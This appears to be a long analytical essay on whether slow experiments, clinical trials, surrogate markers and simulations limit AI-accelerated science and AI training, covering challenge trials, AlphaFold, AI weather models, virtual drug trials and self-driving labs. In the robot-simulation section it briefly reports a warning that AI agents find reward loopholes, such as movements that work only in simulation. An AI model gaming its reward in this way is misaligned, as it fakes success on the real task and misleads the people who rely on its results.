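Extra money can speed up construction by paying for more crews to work at once, but some work can't start until other work is done. If a tunnelling machine digs 15 metres a day, one machine would need more than 16 years to dig the 90.7-kilometre ring of the Future Circular Collider, while eight machines working from different shafts could dig it in about two. But builders have to sink the shafts before the machines can start, and finish a stretch of tunnel before anyone can install magnets in it. Extra money can shorten each stage only until it has as many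 crews as it can hold.

### Deliberate infection

Researchers can shorten some of the wait by accepting a risk to the people they study. In a human challenge trial, they deliberately infect volunteers instead of waiting for them to catch a disease. In March 2021 a team led by Imperial College London began putting coronavirus into the noses of 36 healthy young adults. About half became infected. None of them became seriously ill, but most temporarily lost some of their sense of smell.

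At that infection rate, researchers could give a vaccine to 50 people and a placebo to another 50, and expect about 25 infections in the placebo group. If the vaccine worked as well as Pfizer's, only one or two vaccinated people would be infected. With 100 volunteers, the researchers could show within weeks what took Pfizer tens of thousands of people and several months.

A challenge trial would give a narrower answer. Fifty vaccinated people are too few to rule out a side effect that harms one person in 20, and a trial in young adults can't show whether a vaccine protects old people. The regulator would still want safety data from thousands of people, followed for at least two months. Challenge trials might have helped researchers choose between vaccines in mid-2020, but they would first have had to manufacture the virus and find a suitable dose. The London team infected its first volunteer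 three months after the FDA had authorised two vaccines.

The case for challenge trials is better when doctors can cure the disease and volunteers rarely catch it at home. In 2016 the FDA approved a cholera vaccine for American travellers based mainly on a challenge trial with fewer than 200 volunteers. Antibiotics and fluids reliably cure cholera, whereas in early 2020 nobody had a good treatment for COVID-19.

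*Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It* correctly treats timelines set by ethics rules as choices, not laws of nature. Waiting also harms people. About 449,000 Americans had died of COVID-19 by early February 2021. Deliberately infecting volunteers could have shown sooner whether a vaccine worked, but an earlier result would have saved lives only as fast as factories could supply doses, so the benefit would have been smaller than the death toll might imply. For most slow diseases, researchers don't have this option, because they cannot ethically give people heart attacks or osteoporosis to find out whether a drug prevents them.

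### Whether cheap AI labour changes the price

AI can make parallel experiments cheaper wherever people's time is a large part of the cost. If half of the $41,000 cost per patient went on paperwork, monitoring and checking data, and AI did that work for almost nothing, the same budget would pay for twice as many patients. By the simple calculation, a 4.2-year trial would then take 2.1 years, but if recruitment is the limit, doubling its speed would cut the time by only about 30%. Nurses, scans and hospital beds would cost as much as before, though robots might eventually reduce some laboratory costs.

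Planning could benefit more from parallel work. A company often waits for the result of one trial before it designs the next, partly because designing trials that it may never run is expensive. With cheap AI labour, it could prepare a different next trial for each plausible result and start the right one immediately. That would shorten the gaps between trials, which are partly due to planning. The unused designs would take AI labour but no extra patients.

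Even thinking is not always easy to divide among researchers. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that more researchers speed up progress only if they can do different useful tasks at the same time and combine the results. In his example, a robot factory that hired any number of today's engineers would not double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements over several rounds. Copies of one AI system may also share biases. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

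He accepts that better tools could raise the limit. An accurate simulator of the production line, for instance, would let the engineers test many changes at once. AI systems can also share notes and code much faster than people can, so the number that can work together might jump sharply when they first replace human teams.

AI could even make experiments more expensive by producing more ideas to test. Blekhman describes two AI systems, Google DeepMind's Co-Scientist and FutureHouse's Robin, that did weeks or months of reading and analysis in hours. Robin proposed a treatment for a common cause of blindness. If thousands of such systems each propose a treatment, the trials will compete for the same patients.

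*Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, by the economist Benjamin Jones, models the gain from AI in a field as depending on the share of tasks AI does, how productive it is at them, and how strong the remaining bottlenecks are. For parallel experiments, the strongest bottlenecks will often be the supply of patients, factories and trained staff.

The vaccine programme fits Amodei's view best, because a huge amount of work ran in parallel while a few delays of weeks or months stayed fixed. Narayanan and Kapoor can fairly reply that governments accepted the cost and risk only because it was an emergency. Ordinary trials over the next few years should show who is right about more typical research. If AI greatly lowers the cost per patient and companies respond with larger trials that finish in half the time, money was the main obstacle. If companies instead run more trials and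 each still takes as long, the main obstacle was a shortage of patients or an unwillingness to hurry.

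## Whether simulation and early markers can replace experiments

Skipping or shortening an experiment saves researchers more time than paying for a bigger one. They can try to skip it by predicting the result with a simulation. They can shorten it by using a surrogate endpoint, which means measuring something that changes early, such as cholesterol, instead of waiting for heart attacks.

### When to trust a substitute

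A simulation can be wrong because the program solves its equations badly or because the equations leave out something important. Programmers can catch bad solutions without an experiment, such as by using a finer grid and seeing whether the answer changes. But they need experiments to find out what the equations leave out, and a simulation's good match with experiments in one set of conditions is weak evidence that it is right in very different ones. Pilots can learn to land in a flight simulator because test pilots have landed the real aircraft and recorded how it responded. If nobody has flown that aircraft into a deep stall, the simulator's version of a deep stall is an educated guess.

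A marker can be correlated with a disease without being a valid surrogate endpoint. People with grey hair have more heart attacks, for example, but dyeing their hair doesn't prevent heart attacks. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict standard, under which the marker must capture the treatment's whole effect on the outcome. A marker fails if a drug can change it without changing the disease, or can harm patients in a way the marker doesn't reflect. Hardly any markers meet this standard, so researchers usually accept weaker evidence, that across many finished trials the drugs that changed the marker most also helped patients most.

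### The experiments behind three successes

In 1971 biologists began collecting protein structures in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, and by 2020 it held about 170,000. They had worked out most of these structures by growing a crystal of the protein and firing X-rays at it. Google DeepMind trained AlphaFold on these structures and on a far larger set of protein sequences from many species. The sequences help because parts of a protein that touch tend to change together as species evolve.

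AlphaFold also passed an unusually good test. Every two years since 1994, the organisers of the CASP contest have asked competitors to predict protein structures that laboratories have solved but not yet released. In 2020, AlphaFold's predictions were roughly as accurate as experiments for about two thirds of the proteins. This supports Yudkowsky and Soares's advice to get more out of old data, because anyone could have used the archive.

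AlphaFold does worse on proteins with few known relatives. The computer scientist Anandkumar (2026) warns in *How Do We Build AI to Push the Frontiers of Scientific Discovery?* that the training data contain few examples of many important protein families, and that predictions get worse for proteins outside those data.

The United States carried out its last explosive nuclear test in September 1992. Since then, its weapons laboratories have used supercomputer simulations to judge whether ageing warheads would still work, and they can check the simulations against records of 1,054 earlier tests. They still run physical experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion. To find out how plutonium ages, for example, scientists mixed in a more radioactive isotope so that decades of damage built up in a few years.

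It is hard to say how good the simulations are, because nobody has exploded a stored warhead to check the conclusions. They have been less reliable for conditions less like those in the old tests. The National Ignition Facility in California, part of the same programme, uses 192 lasers to squeeze a pellet of hydrogen until it fuses. Simulations suggested that by about 2012 the pellets would release more energy than the lasers delivered. The early pellets fell far short, and scientists reached that point in December 2022, after another ten years of experiments.

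### Weather that has never happened before

Traditional weather models divide the atmosphere into a grid and solve equations for the movement of air, heat and water. Anandkumar led the team that built FourCastNet, an AI model that instead learned from only about 50,000 samples of weather from the past forty years or so. It runs tens of thousands of times faster than a traditional model with similar accuracy. It still depends on the older physics, because its training data combine satellite observations with a physical model of the atmosphere.

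Forecasters most want warning of weather worse than anything on record, but AI models' training data contain no examples of it. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026) examines places where the weather in 2018 or 2020 broke the record set during the AI models' training period. The AI models mostly beat the leading European physics model over all forecasts, but the physics model did better on the record-breaking events. The researchers concluded that AI models have a limited ability to go beyond their training data.

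*Beyond the record* (2026) disputes that conclusion, because looking only at broken records makes any forecast seem too cautious. Suppose a model predicts 38 degrees with a typical error of two degrees, and the record is 40. The record will stand on most such days. A researcher who examines only the days when it fell will find the forecast too low every time, even if it was right on average. An AI model trained to minimize its average error will tend to avoid extreme predictions, so examining only record-breaking days probably exaggerates its errors more than the physics model's.

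A fairer method is to have each model give probabilities and to score them on all the days. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (2026) does this for extreme heat and finds that the AI models missed far fewer records than the physics model. The ranking depended somewhat on which data were used as the truth. The AI models were clearly better when scored against weather station readings, but some of them were not always better at the highest temperatures when scored against a reconstruction of past weather. The researchers don't rule out a limit on how far AI models can extrapolate.

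These results complicate the idea of an event being "outside the data." A temperature that would break the record in Oslo is ordinary in Madrid, so a model trained on the whole globe has plenty of examples of air that hot. Anandkumar similarly suggests that FourCastNet may have succeeded with hurricanes, which were rare in its training data, because warm ocean air rising into a storm is a pattern distinctive enough to learn from a few cases. She accepts that some AI weather models still can't forecast events so rare that the training data contain none.

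### Learning the physics

Anandkumar argues that AI will contribute most to science by reducing the number of experiments. Proposing more ideas would only lengthen the queue for tests. She mentions an announcement that AI had discovered 2.2 million new material structures. Experiments later showed that many of the materials didn't work as predicted. A laboratory testing 100 a month would need more than 1,800 years to test all 2.2 million.

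Her remedy is to train AI on physical processes as well as text. She led the invention of neural operators, networks that learn how one continuous quantity determines another, such as how the shape of a tube determines the flow at every point inside it. Developers solve the equations of flow for many tubes with slow conventional software, then train the network on those solutions. They can also penalise it when its answers break the equations. The finished network is often thousands of times faster than the conventional software, or more, so engineers can try a huge number of shapes on a computer.

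One team used this method to design a medical catheter that stops bacteria from swimming up the tube into the patient. According to Anandkumar, the design cut contamination about a hundredfold, and the engineers needed only one set of physical experiments to confirm it. They would normally have built and tested several shapes, one after another. The experiments measured bacteria in laboratory tubes, which is an early marker, so they did not show how many infections the catheter would prevent in hospital patients.

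The catheter was a good candidate because physicists know the equations of fluid flow and a bacterium in a tube behaves fairly simply. Knowing the equations doesn't always help, though. Anandkumar notes that, with current methods, exactly solving the equation that governs a molecule with about a hundred electrons would take longer than the age of the universe. AI could learn a good approximation, but it would first need accurate examples, which are expensive.

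In medicine, researchers also often don't know which processes matter. Cardiologists wrongly predicted that pelacarsen would prevent heart attacks because they were wrong about the part lipoprotein(a) plays in heart disease. A network that obeyed every law of physics could have made the same prediction.

### Virtual drug trials

A virtual drug trial has to predict what an untested drug will do, which is much harder than forecasting how patients would do on placebo, as digital twins do. Companies have good reason to want virtual trials, because failure in a late trial can be very expensive. *AI companies run virtual drug trials*, an October 2026 Reuters story published by KSL, reports that Novartis lost $30 billion in market value that September when del-desiran, a drug for a rare type of muscular dystrophy, missed its goal in a late trial. The head of Novartis had expected the drug to earn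 $5 billion a year at its peak.

One forecaster in the story, BioinvestGPT, had correctly predicted five of six trial results. It wrongly predicted that pelacarsen would succeed, after modelling the mechanism incorrectly.

Five correct predictions out of six is weak evidence of forecasting skill. About 58% of Phase III trials succeed, so someone who predicted success for six typical trials would get at least five right about 20% of the time. With only six cases, the forecaster's true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to nearly 100%.

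BioinvestGPT had also made predictions for trials due to report by the end of 2026. It expected Biogen's drug litifilimab to fail in systemic lupus, an immune disease that can attack many organs. Biogen (2026) announced on 3 December that both Phase III trials, with 1,110 patients between them, had missed their main goal, which brought BioinvestGPT's record to six correct predictions out of seven. But this failure was fairly safe to predict. BioSpace's *Biogen’s lupus bet offers mixed results* reports that competitors had recently failed in systemic lupus too, and that analysts at the investment bank Stifel called it historically a very tough disease for drug developers.

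Litifilimab's results also show how fine a distinction a virtual trial has to make. The drug succeeded in a trial of 455 people with lupus of the skin but failed in systemic lupus. Patients with systemic lupus did slightly better on the drug than on placebo, but the placebo groups improved more than Biogen saw in Phase II. A model could miss that improvement even if it described the drug's biology correctly, or predict the failure despite getting the biology wrong.

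A prediction about Takeda's drug zasocitinib in inflammatory bowel disease was apparently still undecided in early December. On 29 October, Takeda (2026) reported good results in psoriasis but gave no results for Crohn's disease or ulcerative colitis.

To tell a forecaster who is right 75% of the time from one who always predicts success, a fair test would need about 80 trials. The company would have to publish its predictions before the results and cover every trial in some category, such as all Phase III trials due to finish next year, so it couldn't pick the easy ones. It should also give probabilities. The usual way to score these is the Brier score:

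score = (probability given − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and a lower score is better. A forecaster who gives a drug a 90% chance scores 0.01 if it succeeds and 0.81 if it fails. Giving every Phase III drug a 58% chance would score about 0.24 on average. A useful model would have to score lower than that, and lower than forecasts based on expert opinion or share prices. The most informative cases would be those where the model disagreed with the experts, unlike pelacarsen, where both made the same wrong prediction.

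Even a forecaster that passed this test would be more useful for choosing which trials to run than for replacing them. Suppose a model is right five times in six, whether or not the drug works. About 87% of the Phase III drugs it favoured would succeed, instead of 58%, which would spare companies many failed trials. But if regulators approved those drugs without a trial, about one in eight wouldn't work, and nobody would have monitored thousands of patients for side effects.

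### A marker that misled cardiologists

People who have had a heart attack often have extra heartbeats, and those with many of them are more likely to die suddenly. In the 1980s many doctors prescribed drugs that suppress the extra beats, expecting this to save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) began testing the idea in 1987. Doctors first gave each patient a drug and checked whether it suppressed the extra beats. They then randomly assigned the patients who had responded to either the drug or a placebo.

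The marker showed that the treatment had already worked in all of these patients. But over an average follow-up of ten months, 63 of the 755 who took encainide or flecainide died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo. The organisers stopped this part of the trial in 1989. The drugs slow the electrical signals through the heart muscle, and in a damaged heart this can set off a different, fatal rhythm.

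The doctors had good data showing that patients with more extra beats died more often. But the data came from people whose hearts had produced few or many extra beats on their own, not from people whose extra beats a drug had suppressed. Cardiologists were also misled, though less severely, by lipoprotein(a), the target of pelacarsen.

The CAST trial needed about 1,500 patients and two years to discredit a common treatment. Regulators have been wary of plausible markers ever since, and they had a second reason to be wary of bone density as a marker.

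### Twelve years to accept bone density

Before the mid-1990s, companies used bone density as a surrogate endpoint in osteoporosis trials because a bone scan takes a few minutes, while fractures take years to add up. In a four-year trial published in 1990, fluoride raised women's spinal bone density by 35%, but the women who took it had no fewer spinal fractures than the placebo group and about three times as many fractures elsewhere. *Proxy Praxis*, from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, explains that fluoride changes the chemistry of bone and makes it denser but more brittle.

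In 2013 a group of academics started a project called SABRE to restore confidence in bone density as a substitute for fractures in osteoporosis trials. Nearly every such trial had already recorded both, so the researchers needed only the existing data, which belonged to many companies. Some datasets had changed owners through mergers, so the researchers had to track them down and then negotiate legal terms for each. By 2018 they had collected and analysed most of the data. ASBMR's *FDA Qualifies First Surrogate Endpoint for Use in Osteoporosis Clinical Trials* (2025) gives the final total as 52 randomised trials with 160,000 patients, from about 15 companies.

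For each trial, the researchers took the drug's effect on bone density and its effect on fractures. They then calculated R², the share of the differences in fracture benefit between trials that density accounts for. For both spinal fractures and fractures outside the spine, at least one measure of density had an R² above 0.65, a common benchmark for a strong surrogate. Diastolic blood pressure, which doctors have long accepted as a marker for stroke, has an R² of only 0.58.

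Even a strong surrogate leaves a lot unexplained. With an R² of 0.65, knowing a new drug's effect on bone density reduces the typical error in predicting its effect on fractures to about 59% of what it would otherwise be (√0.35 ≈ 0.59). Some of the remaining error comes from chance variation in the old trials, so the true link may be stronger.

SABRE first wrote to the FDA in 2018, and the decision took seven more years. The FDA (2025) accepted the marker on 19 December 2025, but only as the percentage change in total hip bone density after 24 months, and only in Phase III trials of treatments for postmenopausal women with osteoporosis who are at risk of a fracture.

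IFP estimates that a density trial would need 500 to 1,000 patients and cost less than $100 million, under a fifth of the cost of a fracture trial. Its estimate that density trials would take less than 18 months looks too optimistic, given the FDA's 24-month measure. Fracture trials take two to five years according to the FDA, so the marker saves at most three years, plus any time saved by recruiting fewer patients.

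Smaller trials also miss more side effects. Merck spent about $1.6 billion in today's money on odanacatib, an osteoporosis drug tested in more than 16,000 women. The drug met its goals for effectiveness, but Merck abandoned it after an analysis showed it increased the risk of stroke. Suppose a drug raises the share of patients who have a stroke from 1.5% to 2%. In a trial with 500 patients in each group, about ten patients on the drug would have a stroke, compared with seven or eight in the other group, and nobody could distinguish that difference from chance.

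AI could have sped up parts of SABRE. Dennis Black, one of its leaders, told IFP that more staff to handle the data would have helped, and AI can now do much of that work. Any company could use the marker once the FDA accepted it, so none had much reason to fund the project, which left it with only about $2 million to spend over more than a decade. Teslo expects AI to help find promising markers and analyse data from many trials, but thinks institutions will remain the main obstacle. SABRE is evidence for her view, since most of its twelve years went on negotiation and review.

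A new marker would take even longer, because researchers would first have to run trials that measured both the marker and the outcome. IFP expects the whole process to take several decades under the current system.

### Where the data run out

A simulation or early marker becomes unreliable outside the range of the data used to develop it. A protein with few known relatives may fall outside that range, and a treatment that works in a new way often does, even if the patients and marker readings look familiar. Fluoride, for example, raised bone density as successful drugs do, but through a different chemical process.

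IFP calls fluoride exceptional and says that today's animal-testing requirements would keep such a drug out of human trials. It is probably right about nearly all the osteoporosis drugs now in development. But AI may be most valuable when it finds treatments that work in ways nobody has tried, and past trials are a poor guide to those. A company with a slightly better version of an existing drug can rely on bone density. The much larger effects Amodei hopes for probably depend on less familiar drugs, which will need more evidence from slow trials that measure patients' health directly.

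Well-tested physical laws can extend the range over which a simulation is reliable. The catheter's designers, for example, could trust their calculations for shapes that no one had built. Anandkumar notes that models that have only learned patterns tend to be overconfident outside their training data, so there may be no warning when one reaches its limits.

Where scientists know the equations or have decades of good records, the evidence favours Yudkowsky and Soares. AlphaFold and FourCastNet got far more out of old observations than most experts had expected. For new drugs, the evidence still favours Narayanan and Kapoor. A test of 80 virtual trials could change that if it included many drugs with new mechanisms. If the model predicted the results for those drugs as well as for familiar ones, companies could reasonably skip many of the trials that now end in failure.

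## Whether slow experiments limit the training of AI systems

AI systems also learn from results, and they may need thousands or millions of them. Slow experiments could therefore delay the training of AI systems as well as the research itself. The length of the delay depends on what developers use to grade the system's work.

### The time it takes to grade an attempt

In reinforcement learning, an AI system makes many attempts at a task and a grader scores each one. The training software then adjusts the system to make attempts like the best ones more likely. The grader can be a program, a person or a physical experiment. The time needed is roughly:

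training time = attempts × time per attempt / attempts run at once

Suppose the system needs a million attempts. If each takes a minute on a computer and 10,000 run at once, they take 100 minutes. If each is a three-day test on living cells and the laboratory can run 1,000 at once, they take 3,000 days, or about eight years.

A bigger laboratory helps less than the formula implies, because developers usually adjust the system after each batch of attempts and so must run the batches one after another. A thousand batches of three-day tests take eight years, however many incubators the laboratory owns. With 100,000 incubators, it could run ten huge batches and finish in a month, but the developers could then adjust the system only ten times.

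Grading times vary enormously between fields. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, point out that checking a formal proof takes seconds, while simulating a new material takes hours and trying to make it can take months. The table takes one plausible time for each and assumes that 1,000 attempts run at once:

| Grader | Time per attempt | Time for a million attempts |
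|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | 10 seconds | 3 hours |
| Simulation of a material | 5 hours | 7 months |
| Test on living cells | 3 days | 8 years |
| Attempt to make a material | 2 months | 167 years |

The slower graders' results are also harder to interpret. According to Bisht and colleagues, the simulation measures the material's stability only indirectly, and a chemist who fails to make the material has to work out whether the material or the method caused the failure.

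### Why mathematics and programming came first

*ChatGPT共同创造者Liam Fedus：数学之后，AI该去实验室了* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology publication 机器之心, argues that AI has advanced fastest in mathematics largely because results can be checked within the subject itself. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts in 17 fields, all produced by an unreleased model. The average result took about as much compute as three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking mode. A month earlier, about 10,000 of the company's AI agents, which work through many steps on their own, spent about 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and produced a related proof. Their combined working time was about 100 years, completed in less than four days. Laboratories cannot speed up cell growth in this way.

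Code can also be checked automatically, because programmers often write small tests of whether it gives the right output. GitHub, the largest public store of code, contains a huge number of these tests. Liam Fedus, who helped to create ChatGPT, credits AI's progress in programming to long reasoning combined with rewards that a computer can verify. He contrasts this with the earlier method of asking people which of two answers they prefer. Those preferences were good enough to make ChatGPT pleasant to use, but they captured style better than correctness.

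Quick grading probably isn't the only reason. Developers had far more code than laboratory records to train on, and as programmers, they had an obvious use for AI that writes code. AlphaFold did very well in a field where the answers come from physical experiments, because its developers could grade it against structures biologists had already worked out.

*AutoResearch AI* (2026), a survey of systems that automate research, concludes that across many fields these systems can operate more independently where a computer can run and check their work than where they depend on physical experiments or slow confirmation.

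Materials science has no archive as good as the one AlphaFold was trained on. Fedus complains that two groups may get different results from the same experiment, and that a phrase such as "we synthesised this material" can leave out a vast number of choices. Researchers also rarely publish their failures, so an AI system trained on their papers learns almost entirely from successes. Bisht and colleagues describe a 2016 project in which chemists trained a model on old, unpublished records of failed attempts to make certain crystals. The model then chose conditions for making new ones more successfully than experienced chemists. The failed experiments had taken years of laboratory work, but they could be used for training only after someone retrieved the records.

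### How a self-driving laboratory works

If physical experiments provide feedback too slowly, one remedy is to automate them. In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses the experiments and robots carry them out. OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks tried this with GPT-5, a general-purpose model released in August 2025. Smith, Wong and colleagues describe the project in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*.

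The aim was to make protein more cheaply without growing living cells. Technicians break bacteria open, keep the protein-making machinery, and add DNA for the protein they want along with a mixture of salts, sugars and other chemicals. The best mixture is hard to predict because the ingredients affect one another. The team tested mixtures with a protein that glows green, so the robots could use brightness to measure how much protein each mixture produced.

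In each round, GPT-5 designed plates with 384 small wells. A typical plate held 78 mixtures, each repeated four times, plus samples for comparison. A program rejected any design the robots couldn't carry out. Other software turned the remaining designs into instructions for a row of carts in Boston. Each cart had one instrument and a robotic arm, and a track moved the plates between carts. The mixtures usually spent 20 hours in an incubator. The robots then measured the glow, and GPT-5 received the results and designed the next round.

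Over six months the laboratory tested about 36,000 mixtures and made nearly 150,000 measurements, or roughly 200 mixtures and 800 measurements a day. Only two of the 480 plates that GPT-5 designed in the main experiment had serious mistakes. In one, a unit conversion error meant that the wells contained just two sugars.

The best recipe cost $422 per gram of protein, 40% less than the previous record of $698, and produced 27% more protein per litre. At the prices the team used, the ingredients for one test of this recipe cost about three cents. A patient in a clinical trial costs more than a million times as much, so researchers can afford many attempts in this kind of biology.

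GPT-5's contribution to the improvement is harder to determine. The largest jump came in the fourth round, when the model first had access to the internet, data-analysis tools and the paper describing the previous record. Ginkgo's staff had also just improved the DNA and the bacterial extract. The $698 figure came from another laboratory, whose methods may have differed in ways that affected the yield. A fair test would give ordinary optimisation software the same robots, paper and number of mixtures.

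Six rounds took six months, but biology accounted for very little of the delay, because a mixture needed less than a day in the incubator. The rest of the time went on running hundreds of plates, buying new ingredients and improving the procedure, and better automation could remove much of it. At one small round every two days, the team could have completed about 90 rounds in the same period.

### What the robots have found elsewhere

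Other self-driving laboratories work on slower or more complicated problems. Researchers at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden used an AI system to study how yeast copes with chemical stress. The Brighter Side of News' *Scientists build an AI that can propose experiments, run them and learn* reports that the system generated 1,933 hypotheses involving 16 amino acids, and that the researchers chose to test those involving five of them. One finding was that a compound called aminoadipate partly protects yeast from formic acid. Even with robots, testing the hypotheses was evidently much harder than generating them.

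The company Radical AI can make and examine more than 25 alloys a day, according to *How Radical AI is building a self-driving materials lab* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026). That is very fast for metallurgy, but a million alloys would take about 110 years at that pace. Even at Ginkgo's pace, a million mixtures would take 14 years.

Some companies nevertheless intend to use laboratories to grade AI models' outputs. Lila Sciences' *Lila's Advanced AI* describes the company's robotic laboratories as a "verifier for science" that supplies the reward signal for training. According to Sacra's *Lila Sciences*, the company has raised $550 million. Smith and colleagues think their project already produced enough data to support reinforcement learning. That may be true for protein mixtures, but learning to make them well would teach a model little about alloys.

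Fedus now runs Periodic Labs, which he founded with Ekin Dogus Cubuk, a materials researcher formerly at Google DeepMind. The company has raised $300 million and is looking for new materials, including superconductors that work at higher temperatures. Fedus doesn't expect to learn everything by trial and error, so the company starts with a language model trained on the scientific literature, narrows the options with simulations, and tests the predictions in its California laboratory. It also keeps the results of failed experiments, with a record of what each one was meant to test.

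Soon after the laboratory opened, its scientists had more data than they could interpret. Faster experiments meant that interpretation again limited the work, at least for a while. In response, Periodic trained a model called Neon on the laboratory's results to read X-ray patterns, which reveal a material's structure.

More data will help only if the AI uses them. *Compressing the Validation Bottleneck* (Hur and Lee, 2026) describes a 2025 test in which researchers shuffled experimental results before giving them to AI systems that chose the next experiments. The systems often chose the same experiments anyway, so they were apparently relying on prior assumptions. Newer models may do better, but it makes sense to repeat this test before buying more robots for a self-driving laboratory.

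Hur and Lee propose saving time by replacing some slow measurements with quick ones. Within one family of alloys, for example, a quick hardness test can predict how much force it takes to pull the metal apart. The hardness test can miss hidden pores that weaken the metal, so their system would order the slower pull test whenever the prediction was too uncertain. They are still building the laboratory to try this out.

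### What still needs human hands

People at Ginkgo prepared the bacterial extract, loaded and unloaded supplies, and wrote the robots' basic procedures. In the first round, repeated measurements of the same mixture varied so much that staff had to change several stock solutions. They also did the final tests, which produced the $422 record, by hand in small tubes, where the mixtures get more oxygen than in the robots' plates. In the plates, the same recipe made about a tenth as much protein.

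Sisson (2026), in *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed*, describes the A-Lab in Berkeley, California, where robots mix, bake and X-ray powders day and night. The laboratory works about 100 times as fast as a human researcher. But when the robots can't recover from a jammed rack or a spilled sample, a graduate student gets a message and tries to fix the problem remotely. Early on, the team had to attach a fake finger to one machine so that the robots could start it.

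People also have to check the conclusions. In 2023 the A-Lab's researchers reported in *Nature* that it had made dozens of new materials within days. They later corrected the paper, after other scientists questioned whether the materials were new and whether the data supported the claims. If training had rewarded the AI for each of those materials, the AI might have learned to repeat the mistake.

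Setting up the robots also takes time. At Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government laboratory, a scientist and an engineer can spend weeks turning an idea into steps that a robot can follow. PNNL's *Agentic AI Bot Helps Scientists Speak to Robots, Speed up Experiments* describes software that uses a language model to do this. Better AI can remove this delay directly, because the work consists of writing instructions.

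### Robots that practise in simulation

More capable robots could take over the remaining manual work, but training them raises the grading problem again. Language models learned from the vast amount of text on the internet, and nobody has a comparable collection of recorded robot movements. A robot that practises in the real world breaks things, and it can practise only as fast as its arms can move.

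Simulation can replace slow physical practice. In 2019 OpenAI trained a robotic hand to turn the faces of a Rubik's cube using about 13,000 years of simulated practice, which would have taken a thousand real hands 13 years. OpenAI kept changing the simulated cube's size, weight and friction so that the real cube would fall within the range of variation covered in training. The real hand solved 60% of moderately scrambled cubes and 20% of the hardest ones, without having practised on a real cube.

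The skill transferred impressively, but the failures came from the part the simulation got wrong. In *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026) still call the gap between simulation and reality a challenging open problem. They also warn that AI agents are particularly good at finding loopholes that earn a reward without achieving the real goal. With a million attempts, a system may find a movement that works only because the simulated gripper never slips.

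How hard a laboratory robot's work is to simulate depends on what the robot handles. Moving a rigid plate from one cart to another is fairly easy, but dispensing a sticky powder that clumps in the nozzle is much harder. Once robots are good enough to do useful work, they can collect real data while doing it. For example, data from each jam at the A-Lab could help train the next robot without requiring extra experiments.

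### Skills that carry over

The eight-year calculation assumes that a system must learn biology through a million experiments. It may need far fewer if it can learn to reason by practicing on problems that can be graded quickly, then apply that skill in a laboratory.

GPT-5's work at Ginkgo is some evidence for this. It designed its first plates without seeing any experimental results. Before the team showed it the previous record recipe, it had also suggested several of the ingredients that made that recipe cheap. Some of these probably came from older papers, but it still had to work out which ones might reduce the cost. OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 Sol helps run quantum computing experiments* (September 2026) described a newer general-purpose model that runs and refines routine measurements on quantum chips. Preparing such a chip can take hundreds or thousands of measurements, and the model runs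 them through ordinary laboratory software, so skill at programming helps directly.

Periodic's Neon, however, is evidence that reasoning skills don't carry over completely. It was trained on one company's laboratory results, and on a test that Periodic built, it read X-ray patterns better than GPT-6 Astra, a leading general-purpose model. But reading X-ray patterns is a narrow task, and specialized models often beat general-purpose ones at narrow tasks.

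A better test of how far skills carry over would train only one of two copies of the same model on laboratory results. Both copies would then work on a problem new to them in a self-driving laboratory, and researchers would count how many rounds of experiments each needed. If the copy without laboratory training did just as well, slow experiments would be holding back AI much less than the table of grading times implies.

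### AI research that runs on compute

Research on AI itself mostly doesn't require physical experiments. To test a new training method, a researcher trains a model and measures how well it performs, all on a computer. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argue that AI could therefore improve very quickly, even without new chips, once it can do all of this research.

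In a simple model of software progress, one AI researcher runs on a fixed set of chips. Each time AI software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many researchers, but discoveries get harder as the easy ones run out. The first doubling of efficiency takes two months. If each doubling takes 1.5 times as much work as the last, the second takes 1.5 months and the third about 1.1, so progress keeps accelerating. If each takes three times as much work, the second takes 3 months and the third 4.5, so progress slows down.

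Eth and Davidson use the results of past research to judge which is more realistic. Epoch AI estimated that each doubling of total research effort on image-recognition software produced about 1.4 doublings of efficiency. A figure above one implies acceleration, but the plausible range runs from 0.8 to 2.4, so the data don't rule out a slowdown.

The main objection is that AI systems that do research need compute to run experiments as well as to think. A million of them sharing the same chips can't run a million large experiments at once, and training each new generation of AI can take months. Eth and Davidson accept that this would slow progress, but reply that better software has also made experiments and training more efficient, so both could keep getting shorter. A three-month training run would take six weeks after one doubling of efficiency and three weeks after two.

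That reply is reasonable, but the historical estimates may be too favourable. Researchers had more and more compute during the years Epoch studied, so some of the progress credited to their effort may have come from larger experiments. With a fixed set of chips, adding researchers could yield less progress.

This dispute barely involves cell cultures or furnaces, whichever side is right. The evidence therefore supports Cotra's worry about rapid progress inside AI companies. It also weakens the eight-year calculation, because better software might learn more from each experiment. A system that needed 10,000 cell tests instead of a million could finish in a month.

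### Drug models and the wait for patients

Narayanan and Kapoor's view is strongest where the missing knowledge is about people. The clearest example is Teslo's loop, in which improving drug models requires patient data that only trials can supply. A self-driving laboratory can run thousands of tests of a drug on cells, but those tests can't show what the drug does to a person.

Suppose a developer wants to learn from a thousand new drugs, which is very few by the standards of reinforcement learning. If it can run 100 small trials at once and each takes a year, this will take ten years. With 50 patients per trial, at the median cost of about $41,000 per patient, the programme would cost about $2 billion. The largest AI companies could afford that, so time would be a greater obstacle than money. They would also need enough suitable patients. Tomašev and colleagues point out that AI could make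 these patients harder to find by designing treatments for ever smaller groups.

Slow trials limit training less than they would if each one produced only a pass or a fail. Blood samples and scans from 50 patients may reveal why a drug failed, and a model could use that information to improve many other drugs. Companies also hold records of thousands of old trials that AI developers have hardly used.

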